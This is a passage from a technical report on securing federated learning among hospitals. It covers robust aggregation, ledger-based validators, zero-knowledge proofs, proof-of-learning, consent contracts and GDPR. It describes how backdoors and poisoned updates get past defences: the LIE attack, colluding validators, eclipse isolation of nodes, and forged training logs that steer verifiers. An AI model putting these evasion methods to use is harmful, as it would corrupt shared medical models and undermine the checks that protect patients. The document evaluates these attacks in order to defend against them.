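Suppose the fifth participant in the earlier example is a children's hospital that correctly finds a value of 3 for its patients. The median of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 3 is 0.6, the same as when the fifth value was 900. The rule limits the hospital's influence just as it limits the attacker's, because it does not take into account why a value is unusual. García-Márquez and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can be hard to distinguish from participants with very particular data.

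*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy on images of colon tissue in nine classes. The images were divided unevenly among 20 simulated sites, so that some had many examples of one class and few of another. With no attackers, ordinary averaging was 77.6% accurate, the median 76.2% and Krum 45.5%. When every site had a similar mix of classes, Krum reached 69.5%. Krum uses only one site's update per round, so it works poorly when no site has a representative set of patients.

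Krum did much better in the experiment on hospital deaths, even though those hospitals also differed greatly. This may be because each hospital balanced its examples of death and survival before training, which would have made their updates more alike. The choice of rule therefore has to depend on the data, and a consortium should test the rules both with and without an attacker.

Differences between hospitals also make harmful updates harder to detect, because when honest updates are already far apart, a harmful one can lie far from the average without standing out. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) presents an attack that exploits these differences. The attackers all use a single pre-trained model that already contains the backdoor, so their updates point in the same direction while those of honest participants vary.

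### Ledger nodes that vote on updates

A fully decentralised system has no single aggregator to apply a robust rule, so some designs ask participants to judge one another's updates. In Biscotti, an elected committee filters out harmful updates. Participants who judge updates are called validators, and later systems differ mainly in what evidence the validators use.

Abed and colleagues describe several ways to test updates. In VBFL, a 2021 system, each validator trains the received model further on its own data and votes according to the change in accuracy. LBFL, from 2024, uses a shorter version of this test and gives credit for the amount of data and training that a participant reports, which others cannot easily verify. T-BFL gives every node the same public test data, so anyone can repeat the test. FLTrust, which has a central server, compares each update with one that the server has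 trained on a small, clean dataset. This method can work even if most participants are dishonest, but it again requires patient records to be held outside the hospitals.

Private test data makes collusion easier. If a VBFL validator claims that a rival's update reduced accuracy, nobody else can repeat the test, and the ledger records only the vote. Several validators could agree to approve each other's bad updates or to reject a competitor's good ones (known as bad-mouthing).

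Private test data also puts unusual hospitals at a disadvantage, even when every validator is honest. A validator with mostly elderly patients may find that a children's hospital's update makes its own predictions worse. With uneven colon-tissue data and no attackers, VBFL excluded 10% of honest updates and LBFL excluded 81%. Abed and colleagues had already relaxed both systems' settings, because the published settings rejected almost every update and training stopped.

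García-Márquez and colleagues studied a different kind of contest, called Proof of Federated Learning. The participants form pools, and a ledger node called a miner averages the updates in each pool. The pool whose model is most accurate on a fixed test set wins the round, and after the other miners check the score, that model becomes the shared one. The researchers report that this protects the shared model as long as at least one pool is free of attackers, since that pool can still win. Their own design, Krum Federated Chain, also applies Krum within each pool, and they report that it works even when every pool is under attack.

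Both methods were tested on everyday images. The contest has particular drawbacks for hospitals. If 12 hospitals form three pools of four, each round keeps only one pool's work. A pool with many unusual patients may rarely win on a test set of typical ones. A model with a backdoor could also win if the backdoor does not affect its accuracy on the test images, which do not contain the trigger.

A defence can also run inside a smart contract, as in *FedBlock* (2024), which is meant to work on any blockchain and stop both dishonest servers and backdoors. *FedBlock* argues that a blockchain is "unaffected by any attack" because the majority of its computers must agree. This overstates the security of even the ledger, since a majority can be dishonest. Agreement also shows only that the computers ran the same test on an update, not that the test can detect a backdoor.

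### Votes that others can check in PoCQ

Abed and colleagues designed PoCQ, short for Proof of Contribution Quality, so that validators need no test data and must publish the evidence for their votes. A round works as follows:

1. Each hospital trains the model and publishes a digest of its update, together with the size of the change in each layer. The network in their tests had about 1.66 million parameters but only four such sizes.
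2. Once all the digests are on the ledger, each hospital sends its update to between four and six validators. The digest of the previous block determines who they are.
3. Each validator compares the update with the others it has received and with its own. It rejects the update if at least two of the four layer changes are more than 2.5 times or less than a tenth of the median size. It also rejects it if the update points clearly against the median direction, with a cosine similarity below −0.1.
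4. The validator publishes its vote and the measurements behind it. The update enters the shared model if validators with more than half of the total reputation approve it.

Publishing the digests first prevents an attacker from adjusting its update after seeing the others. Allowing one unusual layer makes the size test less likely to reject an honest hospital's update. If a hospital's layer changes are 1.2, 0.9, 3.0 and 1.1 times the median, only the third is out of range, so the update passes.

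Each participant also has a reputation score, which starts at 0.5. After the first five rounds, the new score is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the update was accepted or minus 0.1 if it was rejected. A hospital rejected in the next three rounds would drop from 0.5 to 0.35, then 0.215, then 0.0935. Participants who fall below 0.1 are suspended for five rounds, and each further suspension lasts twice as long as the previous one. PoCQ permanently expels participants only for violations that can be proved from the ledger, so an honest hospital with unusual patients can return after a suspension.

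In the main test, 4 of the 20 sites were attackers. With unevenly divided data, PoCQ excluded 93% of updates with added noise, 91% of those with every sign reversed, and fewer than 1% of honest updates. It was much less effective against attackers who designed their updates to look normal. It excluded 7.5% of harmful updates in one such attack, 5% in another, and none in a third called LIE. In LIE, the attacker submits a slightly shifted version of the average honest update, which looks even more typical than the updates from honest hospitals.

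These attackers knew every honest update in the round, which PoCQ would not normally reveal to them. They also did little damage when there were few of them, and ordinary averaging without any defence was slightly more accurate than PoCQ under two of the attacks. The headline claim is that PoCQ improves the precision of detection, the share of excluded updates that were actually harmful, by 49%. Precision rose from 0.391 to 0.581, but PoCQ still let through about 61% of the harmful updates on average.

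PoCQ's main advantage is that it wrongly excludes fewer participants. Across the five attacks, it suspended 4 of 80 honest participants, compared with 25 for VBFL and 42 for LBFL. But it caught only 8 of 20 attackers, while VBFL and LBFL each caught 12. A hospital consortium might well prefer this balance, since wrongly excluding a hospital also removes its patients' data from training.

Here the ledger does contribute to the defence, because anyone can recalculate the size test from the published measurements and identify a validator whose vote contradicts them. Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ against groups of 3, 6 and 9 validators that rejected every update they received, and it expelled all of them without removing an honest participant. It also caught every site that resubmitted an old update or copied another site's exactly, because the digest was already on the ledger. A slightly altered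 copy avoided this check.

Colluding validators could also approve an accomplice's harmful update and invent the direction measurement. Outsiders cannot repeat the direction test because they do not have the updates, and only a participant whose update was rejected may demand the evidence, so nobody has the right to challenge a false approval. Suppose five randomly chosen validators with equal reputation check each update. If 4 of 20 sites colluded, they would form a majority on an accomplice's update about 1% of the time. With 8 colluders, this rises to about 24%. The published tests cover false rejections but not false approvals.

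PoCQ also fails when attackers make up nearly half of the participants and push the model in the same direction. With 8 attackers reversing their updates, accuracy was still 77.6%. With 10, it was 13.2%, little better than guessing among nine classes, and PoCQ excluded 96% of the honest updates because validators were judging them against the attackers' updates. A system like this therefore still needs an identity check to keep out Sybils. Its validators must also be able to read other hospitals' updates.

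### Backdoors and isolated nodes in Swarm Learning

Swarm Learning admits only authorised members, so its main risk is a harmful update from one of them, possibly the elected leader. *Swarm Learning* (Shammar, Cui and Al-qaness, 2025), a survey of 84 papers, describes several attacks and defences.

Chen and colleagues planted backdoors by adding a pattern of pixels to training images. They varied the number of sites, how evenly the data was divided, and whether the attacker acted once or repeatedly. Adding noise during training reduced the effect, as did L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values. According to the survey, they tested these defences on handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects, so it is unclear how much accuracy a medical model would lose.

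In an eclipse attack, as Fraunhofer's *Eclipse Attack* explains, the attacker controls all of a node's incoming and outgoing connections and can feed it false information. If an attacker did this to the hospital with 6,000 patients in the earlier example, the other hospitals might notice only that it seemed to be offline. They might continue without it, because Swarm Learning can merge the models once a minimum number of nodes is online.

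Yang and colleagues combined this with a backdoor. Their attack isolates the sites that contribute the most data, so the backdoor spreads faster and with fewer resources. Honest updates from those sites would otherwise dilute it. Shammar and colleagues recommend using varied connections, verifying the identity of peers and watching for signs that someone controls the traffic. In a small consortium, the hospitals could also agree to stop training whenever a member is missing, although any member could then halt it by disconnecting.

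The leader may also be the attacker. Rongxuan and colleagues continually checked the leader and the other nodes, measuring how far a model's parameters had moved and how much its accuracy had changed. These checks make it harder for a leader to replace the merged model unnoticed, but they have the same difficulty with honest hospitals whose models differ from the rest.

*SwarmShield* (Justine, Manamohan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate defence. One of the researchers works at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which helped to develop Swarm Learning. In each round, the leader collects the parameters of selected layers, usually the last ones, and groups similar models together. Each site receives a trust score based on its model's distance from the centre of its group. Sites with low scores do not take part in the merge, and the ledger keeps a history of the scores.

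Justine and colleagues report that the defence improved accuracy under attack by an average of 24.8% on pictures of everyday objects, and maintained or improved it on images of skin lesions. The attacks included swapped labels and several ways of distorting the training images, but no backdoors. The researchers describe the system as fully decentralised, but the elected leader collects the parameters it uses to judge the other sites. A dishonest leader could try to misuse this role, and an honest hospital whose parameters are far from the centre could be left out of the merge.

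*Privacy-Preserving Byzantine-Resilient Swarm Learning for E-Healthcare* proposes a method for detecting harmful updates without revealing them. The medical centres encrypt their updates, and the system calculates cosine similarity on the encrypted values and penalises updates that point in an unusual direction. The centres must then cooperate to decrypt the merged model. This could ease the conflict between hiding updates and checking them. However, the experiments described use images of handwritten digits and clothing, divided evenly among ten simulated centres. Because the centres' data are so similar, an honest centre is unlikely to send an unusual update. The experiments are therefore weak evidence on whether the method would wrongly penalise a centre with unusual patients, such as a children's hospital.

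## Proofs that training and aggregation were done correctly

An auditor cannot tell from a ledger of digests whether an aggregator published the wrong result, such as 0.35 instead of 0.56. To check, the auditor needs the updates themselves, which can reveal information about patients. The digests also don't prove that a hospital trained at all. The hospital could send last month's parameters with a few digits changed, and the ledger would record them as a new update.

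Some designs use the word "proof" for something much weaker. In Rangwala and colleagues' version of proof of quality, each participant calculates its own model's accuracy and signs the result. They call this a cryptographic proof, but the signature shows only who reported the figure. To check the figure, someone would still have to run the model on the shared test cases.

Proofs of correct computation exist and are much easier to produce for aggregation than for local training. Averaging a parameter across three hospitals takes a few additions and multiplications. Training passes every batch forwards and backwards through the whole network, often thousands of times, and involves random choices. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers training substantially harder to prove than a single answer from a trained model.

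### A proof that 0.56 is the right average

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private numbers behind it. Here, the statement is that the published average is the weighted mean of the updates the hospitals committed to. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses Pedersen commitments, which can be added together, unlike ordinary digests, which are awkward for this proof.

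A Pedersen commitment uses two public points, G and H, on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add such points, but nobody can feasibly work out how many copies of H add up to G. To commit to a value m, a hospital picks a secret random number r and publishes

C = mG + rH

The random part hides m. The hospital cannot later claim a different value, because doing so would require knowing how G and H are related.

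The method works with whole numbers, so the hospitals write 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 as 2, 4 and 7 tenths. With the random numbers 31, 58 and 17 (real ones have dozens of digits), they publish:

- C₁ = 2G + 31H
- C₂ = 4G + 58H
- C₃ = 7G + 17H

Anyone can multiply these points by the patient numbers and add the results:

1,000C₁ + 3,000C₂ + 6,000C₃ = 56,000G + 307,000H

An observer sees only the resulting point, not the numbers 56,000 and 307,000. If the published average is 0.56, or 5.6 tenths, the total for 10,000 patients should be 56,000 tenths. The observer subtracts 56,000G from the point, which leaves a remainder R that should be a multiple of H alone. If the aggregator had published 0.35, the observer would subtract 35,000G, and the aggregator could not express the remainder as a multiple of H.

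The aggregator knows the hospitals' random numbers, so it knows that R = 307,000H. It could settle this simple case by publishing 307,000, but it can also prove that it knows the number without revealing it:

1. The aggregator picks a new random number t, say 1,000,000, and publishes T = tH.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge e, say 3.
3. The aggregator replies with s = t + e × 307,000 = 1,921,000.
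4. The verifier checks that sH = T + eR.

The reply does not reveal 307,000, because t is secret. An aggregator that did not know this number could prepare a valid reply to one guessed challenge but not to two, because anyone with valid replies to both could calculate the number. With enough possible challenges, guessing the right one is almost impossible. In practice, the software derives the challenge from a hash of the published values, so an auditor can check the proof years later without having taken part.

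Lesaignoux and colleagues' aggregator excludes updates that point too far away from the mean, averages the rest, and proves that it did both correctly. They chose this rule because the median and Krum involve sorting or many comparisons, which take a lot of computation to prove. In simulated attacks on models of handwritten characters, tweets and artificial data, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum. The proofs took minutes to generate and check, and hundreds of megabytes to store.

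The aggregator in this system still reads every update. The proof hides which updates the aggregator excluded, even from the hospitals that sent them, so that attackers cannot learn how to stay just inside the limit. The aggregator could therefore exclude a children's hospital from every round without the hospital finding out.

### What the ledger adds to a proof

A proof of aggregation covers only the commitments that go into it. If the aggregator could choose them, it could leave out the third hospital's and still produce a valid proof of 0.35. In *PoCoFL*, George, Mishra and Abidin (2026) acknowledge that their system has this limit. It proves that the aggregator used every update in a recorded set, but not that the set is complete. They suggest an append-only log to address this.

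Lesaignoux and colleagues include such a log, and a proof fails verification if it omits any signed commitment that arrived before the deadline. They give a blockchain as the standard example of a suitable log, but add that participants who know one another could use a broadcast channel instead. A transparency log should also work.

*zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier design in which the ledger's nodes also check the aggregator's proof in each round, without seeing the models. This saves the participants work, but agreement among the nodes does not make the proof more valid, and each hospital could check the proof alone. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and Braghino, 2025) describes a protocol in which participants do the checking themselves, while secure aggregation hides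 their individual updates.

### One round of zkFL-Health

Sharma, Petrovic and Kaushik (2025), in *zkFL-Health*, combine these ideas with secure hardware in a design for hospitals. The hardware hides the updates from the aggregator's operator, and the proof is meant to let everyone else check the result. A round works as follows:

1. Each hospital trains the current model on its own records.
2. The hospital hashes its update together with a secret random number, signs the result and posts this commitment on a permissioned ledger.
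3. It sends the update itself through an encrypted channel to the aggregator's secure hardware.
4. The program inside the hardware checks the signatures, recomputes the commitments and calculates the weighted average.
5. The aggregator generates a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the agreed rule and used exactly the committed updates.
6. A smart contract, run by the ledger's nodes, checks the proof and records it with a digest of the new model.
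7. The hospitals download the model and compare it with the digest.

In principle, this prevents the aggregator from publishing 0.35, because the proof must refer to the commitments of all the selected hospitals. The experiments test much less. Sharma and colleagues simulated five hospitals that trained one model to read chest X-rays and another to predict deaths in intensive care. The AUCs were 0.864 and 0.852, compared with 0.865 and 0.855 for ordinary federated learning. Similar results are expected, since proving an average does not change it.

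The reported time to generate a proof on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, was 45.2 seconds for the X-ray network, which has 8 million parameters, and 112.5 seconds for a network with 23 million. Ordinary processors took about 10 and 25 minutes, respectively. The ledger's nodes could check either proof in under 10 milliseconds.

However, Sharma and colleagues explain that the proof they timed covers "the integrity of the accumulation steps" and not a calculation over all 8 million parameters. They rely on secure hardware for that calculation, so the timed proof does not establish that the aggregator averaged every parameter correctly. They assumed that the hardware was available and reported no test in which an aggregator drops or alters an update. In the abstract, they promise only a plan for evaluating performance, so it is hard to tell how much of the complete system they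 built.

Some of the security claims go beyond what the design supports. Sharma and colleagues call the system "trustless" in a comparison table, although their threat model requires trust in the hardware manufacturer. They also say that each update must be "provably derived from valid local training", but no step of the protocol has a hospital prove that its training was valid. Elsewhere they accept that their proofs show that the computation was correct, not that the data was truthful.

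### Secure hardware and attestation

A hospital asks for an attestation before it sends its update to secure hardware. The processor computes a digest of the loaded program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The hospital checks the signature and compares the digest with the digest of the program the consortium agreed on.

Trusted hardware is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the program runs normally, with no proof to compute. But the hospitals must trust the manufacturer to have designed the chip properly and protected its keys, and must also trust whoever reviewed the program. An attacker may also infer secrets from, for example, the program's timing or its pattern of memory use. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work showing that AI programs in trusted hardware still face risks from the processor's internal workings and from the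 host machine. Storing an attestation on a ledger doesn't remove the need to trust the manufacturer.

Secure hardware can also help check local training. George and colleagues mention Sentinel, a system that attests each participant's training to the server. This would reveal whether a site ran different software, which a signature alone would not. For a consortium that trusts the hardware manufacturer, attestation is probably the most practical evidence that each hospital ran the agreed program, although the hospital still chooses which records to give it.

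### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Another approach is to log the training and have a verifier repeat parts of it. In proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced, the party that trains a model saves checkpoints of the model's parameters at regular intervals. It also records the training settings and the data used between checkpoints. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the result with the saved parameters. Processors round numbers differently, so the verifier has to accept small differences. To save time, it can check only some of the intervals, such as those in which the parameters changed most.

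Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a log takes at least as much computation as honest training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, published the same year, challenged this with an attack that exploits the verifier's tolerance for small differences between logged and recomputed parameters. Suppose a parameter is 0 at the start and 1 in a stolen finished model, and the verifier tolerates a difference of 0.02. The forger invents checkpoints at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and alters the training data so that training on it barely changes the parameter. A verifier who retrains from the checkpoint at 0.30 gets about 0.30. The next checkpoint in the log is 0.31, which is within the tolerance, so the step passes.

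Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that a verifier could block this attack with shorter intervals and a tighter tolerance. But they also produced forgeries that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation of earlier attacks. They showed that a forger who knows how the verifier selects intervals can steer it towards ones that won't expose the forgery. They concluded that making the method provably secure requires a better understanding of how training behaves.

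OVIG, a more recent system by Su and colleagues, compares gradients instead of parameters and sets its tolerance from honest runs on different processors. The trainer commits to the log on a blockchain before anyone knows which intervals the verifiers will check. Su and colleagues tried several attacks on OVIG, and none succeeded. An adaptive attack did get past the original proof-of-learning in at least one setting. OVIG added 14.3% to the computation in a test with a language model.

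Committing to the log first is a sensible use of a ledger, although sending a digest to a regulator would achieve the same thing. Random checks can still miss a forgery. If 5 of 100 intervals are false and the verifiers check 10, they have about a 42% chance of selecting at least one false interval. OVIG therefore also requires trainers to put down a deposit, which they lose if they are caught.

Privacy is the main obstacle for hospitals. A verifier needs the training data to repeat an interval, and Su and colleagues say that OVIG does not protect this data during disputes. An auditor could repeat the work inside the hospital, but a committee of other hospitals would have to receive the patient records, which federated learning is meant to keep inside each hospital.

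### Proving times in 2025 and 2026

Zero-knowledge proofs of training avoid this privacy problem, but they are slow because the prover has to express the calculation as equations in a special form of whole-number arithmetic and account for every intermediate value. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen (2024) needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image-recognition network, and that proving a complete private training run can take around 100 hours, even on a standard set of small images.

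Newer systems handle much larger models, partly by proving less. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves steps of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original language model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also restricts training to a small set of added parameters. VeriDP proves that a site limited the size of each record's gradient and added the noise it declared, which a ledger alone cannot show. The table gives figures collected in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which warns that differences in hardware and settings prevent direct comparison.

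| System | What it proves | Parameters in the model | Time to generate the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLoRA, later renamed VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
| VeriDP | Gradient limit and noise in private training | Up to 11.2 million | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record |
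| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on a test text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on a test text | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At 122 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take 34 hours. Medical models are often much smaller, and VeriDP's figures are for a single processor core. Even so, proving one pass through the records of the hospital with 6,000 patients would take between 34 minutes and 14 hours. Verifying a proof is much faster, taking about 0.2 seconds for the final proof of a whole training run in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*.

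zkLLMPoT avoids the cost of proving each step by ignoring how the model was trained. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't tailor the model to the test. The reported times cover the main operations separately, not a complete proof of the whole model. A hospital that used this method would also have to show the auditor's test cases to the developer, which is a problem if they are patient records.

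PoCoFL similarly proves a property of the result. A hospital commits to its dataset and proves that its trained model's error on those data is below an agreed limit. The proof also ties the hospital's weight in the average to the size of the committed dataset, so a hospital with 1,000 records cannot declare 10,000. In tests with five participants and images of handwritten digits, each participant took about 80 seconds to generate a proof covering only four images, and the aggregator took 121 seconds. Verifiers can see the updates in this version of PoCoFL, but another version encrypts them.

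### Real scans, correct labels and lawful use

None of these methods would detect the swapped tumour labels described earlier, because a hospital can produce a valid proof of training on mislabelled scans. It could also invent 9,000 patients to increase its weight in PoCoFL, as long as its model fitted the invented records well enough.

George and colleagues state that a proof does not show that the committed data are genuine or representative. They suggest that each hospital register a commitment to its dataset when it joins, so that all later proofs refer to the same data, including any errors. Scanners could sign their images to show which machine produced them, but a person or another system would still supply the diagnosis attached to each image.

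A proof also cannot establish that a hospital obtained its scans lawfully. It can show that a particular scan was in the committed dataset, but not that the patient agreed to its use or that the law allowed it without consent. To find that out, an auditor has to examine the hospital's records and approvals.

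## Access rules, consent and data-protection law

A hospital can prove that it trained a model correctly even if it had no right to use the scans it trained on. Some designs therefore add smart contracts that check permission before training starts. These contracts can stop later training on a patient's records but cannot remove what a model has already learned from them.

### How a consent contract works

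MedRec, a 2016 prototype from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this idea to ordinary medical records. The records stayed in each provider's database, and contracts on an Ethereum ledger listed who could read them. A program in front of the database, called the gatekeeper, looked up the contract before answering a request.

A contract for federated learning could follow the same pattern:

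1. The consortium agrees on a list of permitted purposes and gives each one a code. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, a standards body, publishes such codes, for example for research on one disease or for non-commercial use.
2. The patient chooses among the purposes, and the hospital records the choice with an expiry date.
3. A research team submits a training job, stating its purpose, the hospitals involved and the number of rounds.
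4. The contract compares the job with the recorded choices and grants or refuses it.
5. Before each round, the hospital's software asks the contract whether the grant is still valid and which patients it covers.
6. If a patient withdraws, the hospital adds an entry that cancels the earlier one, and the next check takes it into account.

The codes are sufficient only in simple cases. If a patient has agreed to cancer research, someone still has to decide whether that consent covers a model that predicts the cost of cancer care. An ethics committee can decide this and choose a label, which the contract then enforces.

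The consortium also has to decide where to keep the patients' choices. If they are on the ledger, the contract can check them directly, but every node then has a pseudonymous list of people being treated for a particular disease. If they stay in the hospital's database, the ledger needs only a commitment to the current list. The contract then cannot read the list, so it depends on the hospital's statement that it left out everyone who refused.

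### A patient who withdraws after round 20

Suppose one of the 1,000 patients at the first hospital agreed to let it use their data to train a lung cancer model for 50 rounds, but withdraws after round 20. The hospital removes the patient from its list and posts a new commitment. In round 21, its software trains on the other 999 patients' data.

If the patient withdraws after round 21 has begun, a contract that checks the list only at the start of each round lets the patient's data into one more update. If the contract checks again when the update's digest arrives, it can reject the update, in which case the hospital must repeat its training or miss the round.

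These rules bind only systems that check the contract. The files are on the hospital's own computers, and a training program that skips the permission check can still read them. The hospital could also train on all 1,000 patients and report 999, and the contract would accept the update. The actual barrier is software that blocks access to the files without a valid grant, and an ordinary access-control server could run the same check. A ledger adds a shared record of which permissions applied when, which would be useful in a later dispute.

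The contract also cannot take back what was shared in the first 20 rounds. The other two hospitals have copies of the model from each round, and the aggregator may have archived the updates. A contract can record an instruction to delete these files, but not whether anyone followed it.

Later training does weaken the patient's influence. Take a model with one parameter, which in every round moves a tenth of the way towards the best value for the current data. If including the patient changes that best value by D, the patient's effect on the model after round 20 is

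(1 − 0.9²⁰) · D ≈ 0.88 · D

Thirty more rounds without the patient's data multiply this by 0.9³⁰, so the final model retains about 0.04 · D, or 4% of the full effect. The effect is not guaranteed to fade like this in a large neural network, which can memorise an unusual record and keep it through later training. Anyone who saved the model from round 20 still has a copy with 88% of the effect.

### How far machine unlearning helps

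Machine unlearning methods remove the influence of particular records from a trained model. The most reliable method is to train again without those records. In the example, the hospitals would discard 20 rounds and start over, for 70 rounds in total. If two more patients withdrew, one after round 30 of the second run and the other after round 40 of the third, the total would be 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 140 rounds. Collecting requests and retraining once would save much of this work. The GDPR allows some time for this, since an organisation has one month to act on a request, or up to three in complex cases.

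SISA, a 2021 method, reduces the retraining needed after a withdrawal by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. A withdrawal then affects only one model. SISA does not directly fit federated averaging, which mixes all hospitals' contributions in every round. A large consortium could train separate models for several groups of hospitals, but each model would learn from fewer patients.

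FedEraser, also from 2021, removes one participant's contribution from a federated model. The aggregator stores past updates and uses them to rebuild the model without that participant, which is faster than retraining from scratch. However, the method removes a whole hospital's contribution, not a single patient's, and the stored updates may themselves contain personal data.

Approximate methods adjust the existing model, for example with a few training steps that increase its error on the patient's record. They are much faster, but it is hard to show that they worked, because if one membership inference attack fails afterwards, another might still succeed. The adjustment can even expose the patient, because the other hospitals can compare the models from before and after it.

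If the hospitals trained the model with differential privacy and a small ε, any one patient's data had little influence on it, so there is little to remove. A ledger could record that the hospitals retrained the model and which version replaced the old one, but an auditor would have to go to each hospital to check that the old version had been deleted.

### Withdrawal under the GDPR

Withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful under the GDPR, so the first 20 rounds remain lawful if the consent was valid. But if consent was the only justification for storing personal data, the hospital must then delete or anonymise the data, as the EDPB explains in its final guidelines on blockchains, adopted in July 2026. The EDPB adds that organisations should not rely on consent for transactions with individuals if they cannot delete the data about the parties.

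That advice counts against designs in which patients sign their own ledger entries. A patient's public key is a visible identifier that links all of that patient's entries. Having the hospital sign the entries with its own key is safer.

Many hospitals can process patient data for research without relying on consent. The GDPR requires one of several legal grounds for any processing, plus a specific exception for health data, and some of these grounds and exceptions cover research in the public interest. In those cases, a consent contract would offer patients a choice that the law may not require. The EDPB (2026) published draft guidelines on scientific research in April 2026. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, they accept both broad consent, which covers future projects within an area of research, and dynamic consent, which lets people make or change their choices as projects arise.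 A consent contract suits dynamic consent best.

The GDPR also limits a patient's right to deletion where deletion would probably make research impossible or seriously impair it. According to Pearl Cohen's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research*, the draft guidelines explain when such limits may apply. Removing one patient out of 10,000 would rarely ruin a study, but repeating months of training for each request might come closer to meeting the exception. Whether it applies could therefore depend partly on how the consortium designed its system.

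### Deletion and correction on an append-only record

The GDPR gives people the right to have wrong personal data corrected and, in certain circumstances, to have their personal data erased. An append-only ledger makes both hard to do. The EDPB states that technical impossibility cannot justify breaking the GDPR, and it discusses three ways to avoid putting readable personal data on a ledger.

A hospital can encrypt personal data before writing them to the ledger and later destroy the key. The entry is then unreadable until someone breaks the encryption, which becomes more likely the longer the ledger exists. Data-protection law also still treats the encrypted data as personal data.

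Another option is to store a digest made with a secret key or a long random value, which prevents the guessing described earlier. The digest still counts as personal data, but destroying the key or random value should break the digest's link to the patient.

The third option is a commitment that hides its content perfectly, such as the Pedersen commitment C = mG + rH. For every possible value of m, some r gives the same C. In a toy version that counts around a clock of 11 numbers, with H equal to 5 copies of G, the pairs m = 2, r = 1 and m = 3, r = 3 both give 7. Once the hospital has deleted m and r at a patient's request, nobody can work out from the commitment which pair it used, even with unlimited computing power. The EDPB calls such a leftover commitment "useless".

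The guidelines are less clear about digests. In one passage, the EDPB lists digests made with a secret key among the better forms of storage, but in another it advises against recording hashed personal data on a blockchain. Storing a commitment instead avoids this uncertainty.

Correction is often easier because a later entry can cancel an earlier one, although the first remains visible. A second entry is probably enough if a hospital reported the wrong number of patients. But if the original entry reveals something false and harmful about a patient, the hospital may have to make that entry anonymous.

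Deletion also limits later audits. If data from the patient who withdrew were used in 20 updates and the hospital had to delete all 20, nobody could recompute the average for those rounds. Whether the hospital must delete the updates depends on whether they are personal data.

### When updates, digests and models are personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a trained model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, as is the likelihood of obtaining such data by querying the model. Both assessments must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Authorities must decide case by case, and the EDPB expects most models to need a thorough evaluation.

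A model update is also a set of parameters learned from patient data, so the same test should apply to it. Updates will often be harder to defend as anonymous than the finished model, because the aggregator can see one hospital's contribution on its own. In the experiment by Raggio and colleagues described earlier, an attacker could usually tell which centre had trained on a scan. The attacker already had the scan, so this result does not settle the legal question, but a consortium would need a good response to the finding.

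The same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, give the example of a hospital that sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts alone do not identify anyone, so whether they are personal data for the institute depends on whether it could find out who the patients are. An organisation that works on the hospital's behalf is not assessed separately. So if the updates are personal data for the hospitals, they are also personal data for an aggregator that follows the hospitals' instructions.

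The EDPB would give limited weight to a consortium agreement that forbids members to attack one another's updates. It does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, and it wants contracts used only alongside technical measures.

The draft also describes a useful test of whether a conclusion about a person comes from that person's data, which is to compare the results produced with and without their record. Suppose a model predicts that a 62-year-old smoker has a high risk of lung cancer. If it makes the same prediction after training without that patient's record, the prediction comes from general patterns and does not make the model personal data. The model may be personal data if the prediction depends on the record. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much the results can differ with and without one person's record, so a strong guarantee would be good evidence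 of anonymity.

A digest of an update raises less concern. But if the update counts as personal data, it is prudent to treat the digest as personal data too for as long as anyone keeps the update, because the digest points to it. Hospitals can add a secret random value to the update before hashing it. Deleting that value later breaks the link between the digest and the update, even if a forgotten copy survives.

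Lawmakers may still adjust these boundaries. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. A compromise among governments in September 2026 left the general definition unchanged but treated pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). On 21 October, the governments announced their agreed position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so hospitals still have to apply the existing law.

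### Who is responsible in a consortium

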